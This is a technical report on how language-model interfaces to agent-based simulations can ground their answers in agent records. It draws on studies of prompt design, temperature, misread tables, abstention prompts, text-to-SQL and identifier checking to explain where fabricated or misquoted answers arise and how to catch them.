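# Grounding Language-Model Answers in the Records of Simulation Agents

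## Simulation agents, their records and the language model that speaks for them

An agent-based simulation is a program that imitates a town, a market or an epidemic by tracking each of its members individually. Each simulated person, organisation, building or machine is a simulation agent, with its own data and rules of behaviour. Researchers have long read the results from maps, charts and tables, and some newer systems also let users type questions. A user can click on a simulated school and ask "How many pupils are in Grade 3?", and a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT, trained on large amounts of text to produce text) replies in a sentence. The reply will read well whether or not its number came from the simulation. Grounding means making sure that the number does come from the simulation.

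### Agents, rules and time steps

*Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) gives the classic description, in which each agent assesses its situation and makes decisions "on the basis of a set of rules". A rule can be as simple as "if the nearest school has a free place, enrol there". Agents interact with one another and with their environment, which in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) includes physical space and outside factors such as weather or economic change. The modeller writes rules only for individual agents, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges when the program runs.

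That last point matters for anyone who wants to question an agent. Bonabeau illustrates it with a game for 10 to 40 people, in which every player picks two others at random, A and B. If the players each try to keep A between themselves and B, they mill about the room. If the rule changes so that they each try to stay between A and B, they form a tight cluster almost at once, though nobody was told to form one. A player asked to explain the cluster could describe only a small part of its cause. A simulation agent's data has the same limit when the question is about a pattern that thousands of agents made together.

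Most of these programs advance time in steps. At each step the program follows a schedule. For example, it might update the weather, then have every agent choose a new location, then determine which agents grow and which die. The order can be fixed or random, and the agents' choices often involve chance too. A run is one execution of the simulation with fixed inputs, a fixed version of the model and a fixed random seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws.

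Modellers have a standard format for writing all this down, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that calls for a description of every kind of agent, every process and the order of events, in enough detail for a stranger to rebuild the model. It gives modellers the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." The same advice would suit a language model that has to explain an agent's behaviour.

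The protocol also strictly limits what counts as an agent's data. Grimm (2020), in *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, proposes that the state variables are the minimum information a modeller would have to save to stop the simulation and restart it in exactly the same state. This excludes anything that can be calculated from other state variables. For example, a farm's distance from a service centre is not a state variable, because it can be calculated from the two locations. By the same reasoning, a school agent that stores its pupil numbers by grade would normally not store the total, so a person or program has to calculate it when a user asks for it.

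### What an agent record contains

Simulated people usually start out as rows in a synthetic population, a database of invented individuals whose statistics match those of a real place. In *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling*, Torre, Artigues and colleagues (2026) built one each for Spain, France and Italy. For each small census area, they draw household types from the known local mix, give the members ages and sexes, place each household in a dwelling, and then draw whether each person works, studies or does neither. Commuting data determine where the workers and students go during the day.

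The product is a table with one row per agent and eleven fields, including age, sex, type of household, main activity, and identifiers for the home and for the building where the main activity takes place. Two of the fields are easy to misread. The activity field holds a 0, 1 or 2, and only the accompanying description explains that 2 means student. The person identifier numbers people within a household, so it identifies someone only when combined with the dwelling identifier. A language model that receives only the row has to guess how to read both fields. Records elsewhere are similar. For example, the one in *Towards Universal Urban Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (2026), which draws on United States census data, holds an identifier, age, gender, a type (worker, student or homemaker) and the locations of home, workplace or school.

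Epicast 2.0, a simulation of respiratory epidemics, has about 324 million agents, roughly the population of the United States. *Epicast 2.0* (Alexander, Harris and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attributes for each agent. The program simulates each day in two 12-hour steps. It divides the country into communities of around 2,000 agents, each of which has by default a high school, a middle school, two elementary schools, a kindergarten and a preschool. It sorts children into these schools by grade and then into classes. Because Epicast stores grade as an attribute of the child, finding the number of third-graders at a school requires counting across many children's rows. Another simulation might store that number with the school, so that the same English question would need only a lookup. The wording of the question is not enough to determine which method is needed.

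An agent record consists of the agent's properties and its event log, a time-ordered list of what the agent did and what happened to it. MaaSBlender's *Event Specification*, written for a simulator of passengers and vehicles, defines a format with one event per line, giving the event's type, the simulated time, the component that generated it and further details. BEAM's *Event Specifications*, from another transport simulation, lists events such as starting an activity, departing and entering a vehicle. Each event has a time, and most also have a person's identifier.

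BEAM's most informative event is logged when an agent chooses how to travel during the simulated day. It records the chosen mode, the alternatives the agent considered and whether the agent had a personal vehicle available. A log of only departures and arrivals would show that an agent took the bus, but the choice event can also show that the agent had no car available, which helps explain the choice. BEAM does not log this event when the choice happens outside the simulated day, so even its logs leave some trips unexplained.

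### A language model as interface and as engine

Language models do two different jobs in simulations, and published work often mentions them together. In the first, the language model is an interface that turns questions and records into conversation, while ordinary program rules decide what the agents do. The Social Digital Twinner, a Norwegian prototype by Gürcan, Falck and colleagues, described in *Towards an LLM-powered Social Digital Twinning Platform* (2025), works this way. In the second, the language model is the engine, and its output is the agent's behaviour.

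*Generative Agents* (2023) describes the best-known engine, which simulates 25 characters in a small town called Smallville. At each time step, a language model writes a sentence about what a character is doing, and the program turns the sentence into movement on the map. Each character has a memory, also in plain English, to which the program adds whatever the character perceives. Before the model writes the next action, a retrieval function selects the memories that score highest on recency, importance and relevance. Users can interview the characters, and the same model writes the replies using the same memory.

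Most research has used language models to build simulations rather than to interpret their results. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a literature review with a search date of March 2025, examined 22 papers that combined language models with agent-based modelling. Twenty used the language model in building the simulation, mostly for the agents' reasoning, decisions or communication. Only one was mainly about interpreting results. There is therefore little direct evidence on how well language models report on rule-driven agents, and the closest substitute is the much larger body of work on question answering over tables and databases.

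Removing the language model from an interface system and rerunning the simulation changes no value in any record. Because the records don't depend on the model, a reader can check its replies about the run against them, and if a reply disagrees with the record, the reply is wrong.

An engine system also saves its state, which can expose plain mistakes. In *GOD*, Luo and Guan (2026) present a control room for towns of model-driven agents, where an operator can question an agent without changing anything in the world. They compared 182 answers with the nearest saved frame of the simulation, and 169 contained the right location or a matching piece of the recorded action. An agent's reasons are harder to check, because a language model generated the action and there is no written rule to consult. When asked for a reason, the model writes new text from the agent's profile and recent context. That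 text may fit the agent's history, but no separate source can confirm that it gives the actual cause. The 2025 review draws the same general contrast between rules that anyone can inspect and language models whose decisions are hard to trace.

Checking is more pressing because of who uses these interfaces. In *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 97 works on how people interact with agent-based simulations. They conclude that plain-language access lets people without programming skills use simulations, but that language models have also made the outcomes harder to evaluate with traditional statistics. The users who gain most from a conversational interface are probably also the least likely to open the underlying table.

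### Grounded, right and checkable

An invented example illustrates the terms. A simulation has a school agent whose record holds the following pupil numbers.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 41 | 38 | 44 | 36 | 40 | 39 |

Grounding means making an answer depend on specified data instead of on what the model learned in training. One way to test for this is to change the Grade 3 entry from 44 to 52 and ask the question again. If the answer is grounded, it will change too.

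This report uses "hallucination" to mean a statement presented as fact that the agent records do not support. *Generative Agents* gives two examples. A character named Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, was an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". The language model had confused a resident of Smallville with the eighteenth-century author. Another character, Isabella, knew that Sam was running for mayor but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko's error clearly comes from training data. Isabella's is harder to spot because it is a small, plausible addition to something true.

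An answer is verifiable if a reader or a program can check its statements against identified records by a repeatable procedure. The Smallville researchers made this kind of check when they measured how far news had spread through the town. Whenever a character claimed to know about the election or a Valentine's Day party, they looked in that character's memory for the conversation where the character had heard the news.

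An answer can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a user asks how many pupils the invented school has in Grades 2 to 5, and the model adds up all six grades and replies 238. Every number in the sum came from the record, but the reply is wrong because the four grades have 158 pupils. An answer can also match its data and still be wrong about the world. The synthetic population of metropolitan France that Torre and colleagues built is 2.51% smaller than the real one, so an exact count of its agents would be about 1.6 million people too low.

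Conversely, an answer can be correct but impossible to confirm. Suppose the model's answer is that Grade 3 had fewer pupils at the start of the simulated year. If the simulation overwrote the old figures and logged no enrolments, nobody can check this, and under the definition above it counts as a hallucination even if it is true. A lucky guess, by contrast, can be checked but is still ungrounded. If a model that was not given the record correctly answers "44" for Grade 3, one successful check would not reveal that the answer was a guess.

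Checks differ in which errors they catch. Luo and Guan looked for matching strings of text, and they warn that such matches do not establish grounding in meaning. A reply that names the right building but invents the agent's reason for being there would pass this kind of check.

### Five questions for the invented school

What counts as checking depends on what the user asked. Five questions to the invented school cover most of the range.

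1. **A stored value:** "How many pupils are in Grade 3?" The checker opens the record and compares the reply with the entry for Grade 3, which is 44.
2. **A total:** "How many pupils are there in Grades 2 to 5?" This is an aggregate, a value computed from several stored values, so the checker confirms that the reply used the right four entries and adds them again to get 158.
3. **A summary:** "What does enrolment at the school look like?" The checker splits the reply into separate statements, compares each with the six numbers, and considers whether an omission would mislead a reader.
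4. **A reason:** "Why does Grade 4 have the fewest pupils?" The checker follows the 36 back through the event log to the rules that produced it.
5. **A what-if:** "How many pupils would Grade 1 have if a second school opened nearby?" The checker adds the second school, runs the simulation again with several random seeds, and compares the results with runs that lack it.

The six numbers are enough to answer the questions about the stored value, the total and the summary, but not the question about the reason. If the modeller simply typed in 36 as a starting figure, the simulation contains no reason, and the correct reply is that there is none. The what-if question can't be answered from the record either, because it concerns a run that has not yet taken place. A language model given only the table can still answer either of these last two questions with a confident paragraph about birth rates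 or parents' preferences.

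## Answering from a record placed in the prompt

The simplest way to ground an answer is to paste the agent's record into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it writes a reply. The program copies the record, adds the user's question and sends both to the model, with no search or database query. The Social Digital Twinner, a Norwegian prototype by Gürcan and colleagues, works this way. Gürcan and colleagues published the wording of its prompts, so readers can see which parts of the design restrict a reply to the record and which allow it to depart from it.

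### Inside the Twinner's prompt

An agent in the Twinner gets its data from the roles it plays. For example, a building that plays the School role represents a real Norwegian school and holds the number of pupils in each grade, taken from national school statistics. Another role, Interlocutor, lets any agent hold a conversation. The user picks an agent on a map and types a question, and the program sends the language model the agent's properties, a log of its past actions and the conversation so far. Because the conversation is included, a user who has asked about Grade 3 can then type "And Grade 4?" and get a sensible reply.

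Two pieces of prewritten text accompany the data. The first opens the conversation and tells the model to be as concise as possible and to answer "I do not know" if it does not know. The second is a template that the program fills in for each agent. For the invented school, it would give the school's name, role and environment, then its six pupil numbers as data the model can access. The rest of the template tells the model to act directly as the school, to "leverage your knowledge and the provided data" and to generate "the best possible answer or solution".

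The words "your knowledge" are a problem because they encourage the model to draw on its training as well as on the record. Neither text limits the model to the record or specifies which source to use if the two disagree. The sources could well disagree, because the Twinner's schools are real. A web page in the training data might give an older enrolment figure for the same school, and a reply that used that figure would look exactly like one that used the record.

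The instruction to admit ignorance has a similar gap. It applies when the model does not "know" the answer, which is different from the answer being missing from the record. If a user asks why Grade 4 has the fewest pupils, the model can give plenty of possible reasons that are not in the record. The request for the best possible answer also pushes the model towards answering.

Gürcan (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Social Agents*, argued that most current systems are "weakly grounded" in roles, norms and intentions, and that persona descriptions should supply the missing grounding. This is a different sense of grounding, concerned with whether a school agent behaves as a school should. An agent could do that perfectly and still give the wrong number of pupils.

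### What the Twinner's design guarantees

Gürcan and colleagues describe three kinds of answer. A school agent can report stored facts, such as the number of pupils in each grade, and aggregates, such as the total for Grades 2 to 5. Agents can also offer higher-level suggestions. A resident, for example, might propose improvements to its own living conditions that could keep it from dropping out of school. Gürcan and colleagues write that grounding the factual answers in the underlying data "ensures both transparency and verifiability", and they call the aggregates "straightforward to verify".

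The Twinner uses its language model only to reply to users, so anyone who has the record can check a reply against it. Checking a single pupil number takes a few seconds.

The design makes it possible to check a reply against the record, but Gürcan and colleagues describe no component that does this before the user sees the reply. They also describe no view that shows the record beside the reply or marks the entries the reply used. The screen shows only the map on one side and the conversation on the other. A user who doubts a number has to find the record some other way, and only authorised users can access the stored data.

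The suggestions are harder still. A resident's record may show a long journey to school but not the effect of a shorter one, so only a new run of the simulation could test a suggestion to move closer.

The Twinner's creators write that their techniques "have not yet been formally evaluated", and they include accuracy in what still needs assessment. They do not report how often the replies match the records, even for single stored values, and they do not name the language model they used. Any estimate of the error rate therefore has to come from tests of other models on other supplied material, mostly tables and long texts.

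### What temperature 0 does

Gürcan and colleagues also set the model's temperature to 0, in their words "to minimize the influence of internal biases". Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

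pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose a user asks the invented school about Grade 3, and the model mistakenly attends to the neighbouring column. For simplicity, treat each number as one token. At temperature 1, the model gives the wrong entry, 36, a probability of 60% and the correct entry, 44, 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong entry rises to about 69%. At temperature 0, the model writes 36 every time. If the correct entry had been slightly more probable, the model would have written 44 every time instead. Temperature 0 removes random variation, but it doesn't correct a bias from training, because that bias is in the model's scores, which the temperature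 setting doesn't change.

Repeatable replies help someone testing the interface, because an error that appears once will tend to reappear under the same prompt. They are less helpful to a user who asks a question twice as a precaution, because the second reply will probably repeat the first and the user may take the agreement as confirmation. In the Twinner, the first reply is also added to the conversation history, so any mistake in it is part of the model's input when it answers again.

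Language models can still fabricate answers at temperature 0. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four production models at this setting in *Not All Needles Are Found*, and all four invented answers to some questions that the supplied text could not answer.

### Misquoting a table

A model that relies entirely on the record still has to copy the right entry. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get this wrong, calling the mistakes data referencing errors. They divide them into incorrect citations, where the response gives a value that does not match the table (such as Grade 4's number for Grade 3), and omissions, where it leaves out part of what it needed to list (such as Grade 5 in a list of the school's grades).

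Their examples show how basic the errors can be. One question asked which country had won the most silver medals. The correct answer was Sweden, with 4, but the model misread the Soviet Union's 7 gold medals as silver and named the Soviet Union, which had won 3 silvers. Another asked for the number of first places in a table of 20 cycling results. The model listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places instead of 17. It rechecked its work several times but left out the same row each time. Yang and colleagues found that models often repeat a first error in this way, relying more on their own earlier text than on the table.

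The main comparison used WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, with each table written into the prompt. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the responses given the correct answers. Three PhD-level annotators reviewed 100 of its judgements and on average found 92.67% of them correct. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Responses with a data referencing error | Correct final answers |
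|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96% | 59.78% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama4-Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

All of these except Llama4-Scout are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The reasoning models' error rates range from 5.71% to 46.04%. Yang and colleagues report that their models have 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama4-Scout fits that range only if we count just the parameters it uses at any one time. Within the Qwen3 family the larger models made fewer errors, but size did not predict the error rate across families.

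These percentages count responses with a referencing error anywhere, including in the working, even if the final answer is correct. Of Qwen3-8B's flawed responses, 46.89% ended in a correct answer, so only about 7.5% of all its responses combined a referencing error with a wrong answer. Both the overall error rate and this lower rate matter for a Twinner-style interface, because a user may want only a final answer, such as one pupil number, or may also read the reasoning steps that the Twinner's template invites and see the errors there.

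These rates apply better to some agent records than to others. Qwen3-8B's rate stayed between 14.04% and 17.54% across three table formats but rose to 33.57% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data. A school record with six numbers is probably easier to read than most of these tables, but an Epicast agent with 25 attributes or a transport agent with a long event log gives the model many more chances to read a neighbouring value by mistake. The tests used temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so the rates could be higher or lower at the Twinner's setting.

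There is little evidence on larger models. Yang and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models as answerers. They show that Claude Sonnet 3.7, judging without the correct answer, accepted the mistaken 7 silver medals and checked off every other value in the list. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested commercial models, but on prose and in the cheaper versions that companies use for high-volume work. When asked for facts that the text stated outright, three of the four models got between 96.4% and 99.4% right, and Claude-4.5-haiku got 78.7%.

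The evidence on the newest models is only suggestive. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it was more likely to omit key facts. Questions about software differ greatly from questions about a school, but the result gives some reason to doubt that omissions disappear as models improve.

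### Reducing the misquotations

Yang and colleagues found that a firmer prompt reduced errors only slightly. When they told Qwen3-8B to use only the table and not to "omit, miscite, or fabricate information", its error rate fell from 14.04% to 12.50%. That instruction is much stricter than anything in the Twinner's prompts. Training on table questions improved accuracy but did not reduce referencing errors. Table-R1-Zero-7B, which other researchers had trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 76.10% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.32% for the original model, but its rate of referencing errors was slightly higher, at 19.29% compared with 17.56%.

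Yang and colleagues got better results with a second model, which they call a critic, that checks the response against the table. In one of its two uses, filtering, the answering model writes eight responses to the same question, and the critic keeps those with the fewest referencing errors. On WTQ questions where some of Llama4-Scout's responses contained an error and some did not, filtering raised average accuracy from 57.02% to 69.89%. Choosing the most common answer among the remaining responses raised it to 73.11%, compared with 64.06% when choosing the most common answer among all eight.

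In rejection sampling, the critic reads the response piece by piece, and the answering model rewrites any piece that fails, up to eight times. The largest gain across a whole test set was 11.96 percentage points, for Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3-8B gained less than 2 points on each of the three test sets. Because rewriting alone often produced a clean passage, Yang and colleagues conclude that the errors are mostly avoidable slips, not a limit on what the models can do.

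These gains came from using Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the critic and giving it the correct answers, which a live interface does not have. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small critic of 4 billion parameters that works without them. With this critic, Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 10.08%, and Distill-Qwen-7B's from 46.04% to 30.59%. The reduction is useful, but about one in ten responses from Qwen3-8B would still contain an error.

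Adding such a critic to the Twinner would also require a temperature above 0, at least for the retries. Filtering and rejection sampling both depend on the answering model writing something different on the next attempt. At temperature 0, the model picks the highest-scoring token at every step, so eight attempts at the same prompt would produce essentially the same response.

### Telling a model to admit ignorance

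When the record does not contain an answer, the Twinner relies on the instruction to reply "I do not know". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested a stricter version of this idea. They shortened Balzac's series of novels *La Comédie humaine* to various lengths and inserted invented facts about fictional characters. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the supplied text. Each quiz had 30 questions, some asking for a stated fact, some requiring an inference, and some testing whether the model would recognise that the information was missing.

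Every model took the quizzes under two prompts, both of which allowed answers that followed clearly from the text. The stricter prompt also told the model to answer that the text did not mention the information if the text neither stated nor implied it, and ended with "Don't make it up." ChatGPT-5-mini, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers, including its own. A human grader re-marked a sample of 60 answers and agreed with its grades on 59. In the table, "faithfulness" is the score for not fabricating answers, averaged over all text lengths and fact positions.

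| Model | Stated facts found: standard prompt | Stated facts found: strict prompt | Faithfulness: standard prompt | Faithfulness: strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The strict prompt affected ChatGPT-5-mini greatly, Deepseek modestly and the other two models hardly at all. Even with it, faithfulness was only 82% to 91%. An instruction to abstain is therefore worth including, but its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

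Under the strict prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini fabricated less but more often replied that the text did not mention facts that were there, a loss Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the "safety tax". The loss was largest when the text filled the model's whole capacity of 272,000 tokens, where the strict prompt reduced the share of stated facts it found from 89% to 72%. In a separate test, they scattered ten facts through a text of full length. When most of the facts lay near the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini found none of them under the strict prompt. That test used only one quiz for each arrangement of facts, so the exact score deserves less weight than the averages.

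A school's six numbers don't approach such lengths, but the Twinner also sends the action log and the conversation history, which both grow. A false "I do not know" about an event in the middle of a long log is also an error, and it is hard to catch because the reply contains no statement for a user to compare with the record.

The Twinner's own instruction is milder than the strict prompt. It does not forbid guessing, and it refers to what the model knows, while the strict prompt refers to what the text contains. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect milder wording to cause fewer false refusals and more fabrications, but they did not test this.

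### Guess rates without a record

Artificial Analysis publishes a more current measure of how readily models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

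The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and a low rate means that it mostly declines them. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11%. Its wrong answers therefore made up 11% of the remaining 42%, or between 4 and 5 of every 100 questions.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates can also change sharply from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the November rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher than GPT-6 Astra's. An operator who replaces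 the model behind an interface with a newer one could therefore get more guessing.

These figures apply only partly to a simulation interface, because the test supplied no records. When the agent's record contains the answer, the model has to find and copy it rather than recall it. A model that guesses on 59% of the facts it cannot recall may copy "44" from a six-column table without difficulty. The tests by Yang and colleagues are the better guide for such questions.

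The rates are more relevant to questions the record can't answer. A user might ask the invented school for the head teacher's name, or why Grade 4 is small. The model should recognise that it lacks the information and decline, much as it should in the recall test. The comparison is still loose, because a model can probably notice that a short table has no column for head teachers more easily than it can notice a gap in what it learned in training. The Twinner's template may make declining harder, though, because it tells the model to speak as the school, and a school would be expected to know who runs it.

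The recall test also gives a reason not to choose an interface model by its general knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the models they tested, both at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Some less knowledgeable models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, guessed much less. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems that use outside tools to answer questions, because a model that declines to guess can look the answer up instead. An interface to a simulation can likewise take its facts from the records, so wide general knowledge adds little to the answers, and it gives the model more material for a plausible guess when a record has nothing on the subject.

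## Fetching records with queries and tool calls

Unlike a record with six pupil numbers, a simulated population does not fit into a prompt. The 324 million agents in Epicast 2.0, with 25 attributes each, have about 8 billion values in total. Even if each value took only one token, a model with room for 272,000 tokens could read fewer than 11,000 of those agents at once. Small simulations can also be too large. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes simulated factories, most with only six stations. A 30-day run of one factory filled 15,000 to 18,000 database rows, and the language model that answered questions about it had room for about 32,000 tokens, or roughly two per row. A larger capacity would help only up to a point, since Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found that models can overlook facts in very long texts.

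An interface to a large simulation leaves the records in a database and fetches only the rows needed to answer a question. In one method, called text-to-SQL, the language model translates the question from ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Alternatively, the model can make a tool call, a structured request to a program that the developers wrote in advance.

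Whether it writes a query or calls a tool, the model no longer receives the agent's record, only the data its request returns. If the request was wrong, the reply can match that data exactly and still be wrong about the agent.

### From question to answer

Suppose the invented school is called Hill Road and is one of 60 in a simulated town. A user types, "How many pupils are in Grade 3 at Hill Road?"

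The interface first has to identify the agent. The database lists the school under the code SCH-017, so the interface has to match the school's name to that code. The model may invent a code, pick the code of a school with a similar name, or use only part of an identifier. In the data from Torre and colleagues, a search for person 2 without the dwelling identifier would return someone from every household with at least two members.

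Next, the model chooses a tool or writes SQL. A tool for enrolment figures might have one blank for the school and one for the grade, so the model can go wrong only in its choice of tool and in what it puts in the blanks. SQL can answer questions that no developer foresaw, but it leaves more room for error. For Grade 3 the query might be:

```sql
SELECT pupils FROM enrolment
WHERE school_id = 'SCH-017' AND grade = 3;
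```

To write a query, the model needs the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) divides the common mistakes into database errors, such as nonexistent columns or misstated values, and logic errors, such as combining tables unnecessarily or getting the arithmetic wrong.

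*Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) gives a full example from a system with four tools, which list the tables, fetch the schema, check a query's syntax and run the query. The question was how many superheroes have blue eyes. The model listed the tables, read the schemas of two of them, wrote a query that matched each superhero to an eye colour, checked the query, ran it and answered 234. The query searched for "Blue", although the user had typed "blue". In a case-sensitive database, the user's spelling would have produced a count of 0, and the syntax check would have found nothing wrong.

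Failures are easiest to notice when the query runs, because a misspelled column or a query that takes too long usually produces an error message. The main precaution is to limit what a query can do. SQL can change data as well as read it, and an interface that only reports on agents needs only read access. The query tool in *HybridResearcher* (2026), a research system that works with databases, accepts one read-only query at a time, stops it after 120 seconds and returns at most 500 rows.

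If a tool caps the number of rows it returns, the model may mistake a partial result for a complete one. For example, if 800 pupils take the bus and the tool returns 500 of them, the model may answer "500" unless the tool also reports that it cut the list short. A faulty filter can also return too many or too few rows without any error, which Eizaguirre and colleagues call a silent failure.

Finally, the model writes the answer. It can still copy the wrong value, as Yang and colleagues found with tables in the prompt, or leave out a condition from the query, such as the date the figure refers to.

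The extra steps also take time. On eight fairly easy questions, Eizaguirre and colleagues measured average times from 6.55 seconds for GPT-4o to 79.63 seconds for GLM-5. The syntax check took between 42% and 72% of the total, even though it can't detect a query about the wrong school.

### The station that did not exist

Chethan's work is unusually direct evidence because its database holds the output of a simulation. The program simulates a production line minute by minute and logs orders, inspections and defects. Each station has its own processing times and failure rate, so the stations count as simulation agents. A language model, Qwen3-32B, answered questions by calling twelve prewritten tools, which at first accepted any text as a station's identifier.

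During development, someone asked for trends in non-conformances (failures to meet the specification) at the bonding station. The model filled in the identifier "BOND-1", which didn't exist; the database listed the station as S4. The query was valid SQL, so it ran without an error and returned no rows. The model treated the empty result as an absence of defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

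The reply also discussed adhesive curing temperatures and cited an aerospace process standard. The query returned no rows, so these details can't have come from it, but they probably made the answer more convincing to anyone who knew the industry. Rerunning the query wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since it would have returned no rows again. A checker would have had to read the query and know that BOND-1 was not a real station.

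Chethan then measured how often this happens. The experiment used six configurations of the simulation: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and drink, and warehousing. Each configuration got 12 questions, one per tool, for 72 in total. The questions used everyday names, such as "the bonding station", so the model had to supply the identifier. The model answered every question twice at temperature 0, once with tools that accepted free text and once with tools that accepted only values from a fixed list, such as S1 to S6.

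When the model wrote identifiers as free text, it invented one for 31 of the 72 questions (43%), and only 14 questions got a correct result. The share of invented identifiers ranged from 33% in the warehouse to 50% in the pharmaceutical and food factories. The invented names were plausible, such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" for the station that compresses tablets. When the model chose from the fixed list, it invented no identifiers and all 72 results were correct.

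Chethan's account of the other failures is inconsistent. The results table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but according to the text, 27 of those 31 identifiers led to empty results. If the text is right, 27 questions have no explanation. The 43% figure is the same either way, but the number of empty results is uncertain.

The study is also narrow. Chethan, its only author, works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, and the team that built the simulation also wrote the six configurations. Five have six stations and the other has 14. Chethan tested one model and warns that the 43% figure applies only to that model, since others may invent more or fewer identifiers.

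### Checking the identifier before the query runs

To fix this, Chethan uses a program that looks up every identifier before a query can reach the database. If the model passes BOND-1, the program rejects the call and returns the valid options, S1 to S6, and the model retries with S4. The 0% follows from this design, so it should hold for any model whose queries go through the same check.

In the experiment, each value on the list also came with a description of the station, including its possible defects and the standards that apply to it. Chethan expects a plain list would prevent most of the inventions but did not test one separately. The experiment also left out the simpler option of putting the valid identifiers in the prompt and relying on the model to use them.

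The check does not catch an identifier that is real but wrong. If the model had entered S3, the riveting station, the user would have received accurate figures about the wrong station. The model made no such mistake in 72 questions, but it had only a handful of stations to choose from. In a town with 60 schools, some with similar names, this could become the more common error.

A program can confirm almost instantly that a given resident exists, even among millions, but a list of millions of residents doesn't fit into a tool's description. For large populations, the interface would instead have to search by name, address or other details and let the user choose among the matches. The Social Digital Twinner avoids this problem for questions about a single agent, because the user's click on the map identifies it. The click doesn't help when the user names a second agent in words, as in "How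 does this school compare with Hill Road?"

### Writing down what the data mean

A query can select the right agent and still be wrong, because a schema names the columns but often doesn't explain what their values mean. In the data from Torre and colleagues, for example, a 2 stands for a student. Database specialists call a written or programmed set of definitions for the data a semantic layer. It may specify which table to use for each kind of question, how to calculate each measure and what each code stands for.

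In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) report an April 2026 test of how much a short document of this kind helps. They wrote 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables. Three leading models answered them twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema plus about 2,200 tokens of definitions. Each model had to write its query in one attempt, without seeing any data or results. The researchers dropped one question because the query for its correct answer used too much memory, which left 99.

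| Model | Correct with schema only | Correct with schema and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

On this database, the document mattered more than the choice of model. It produced gains of 17 to 23 percentage points, far larger than the differences between the models, which were not statistically significant.

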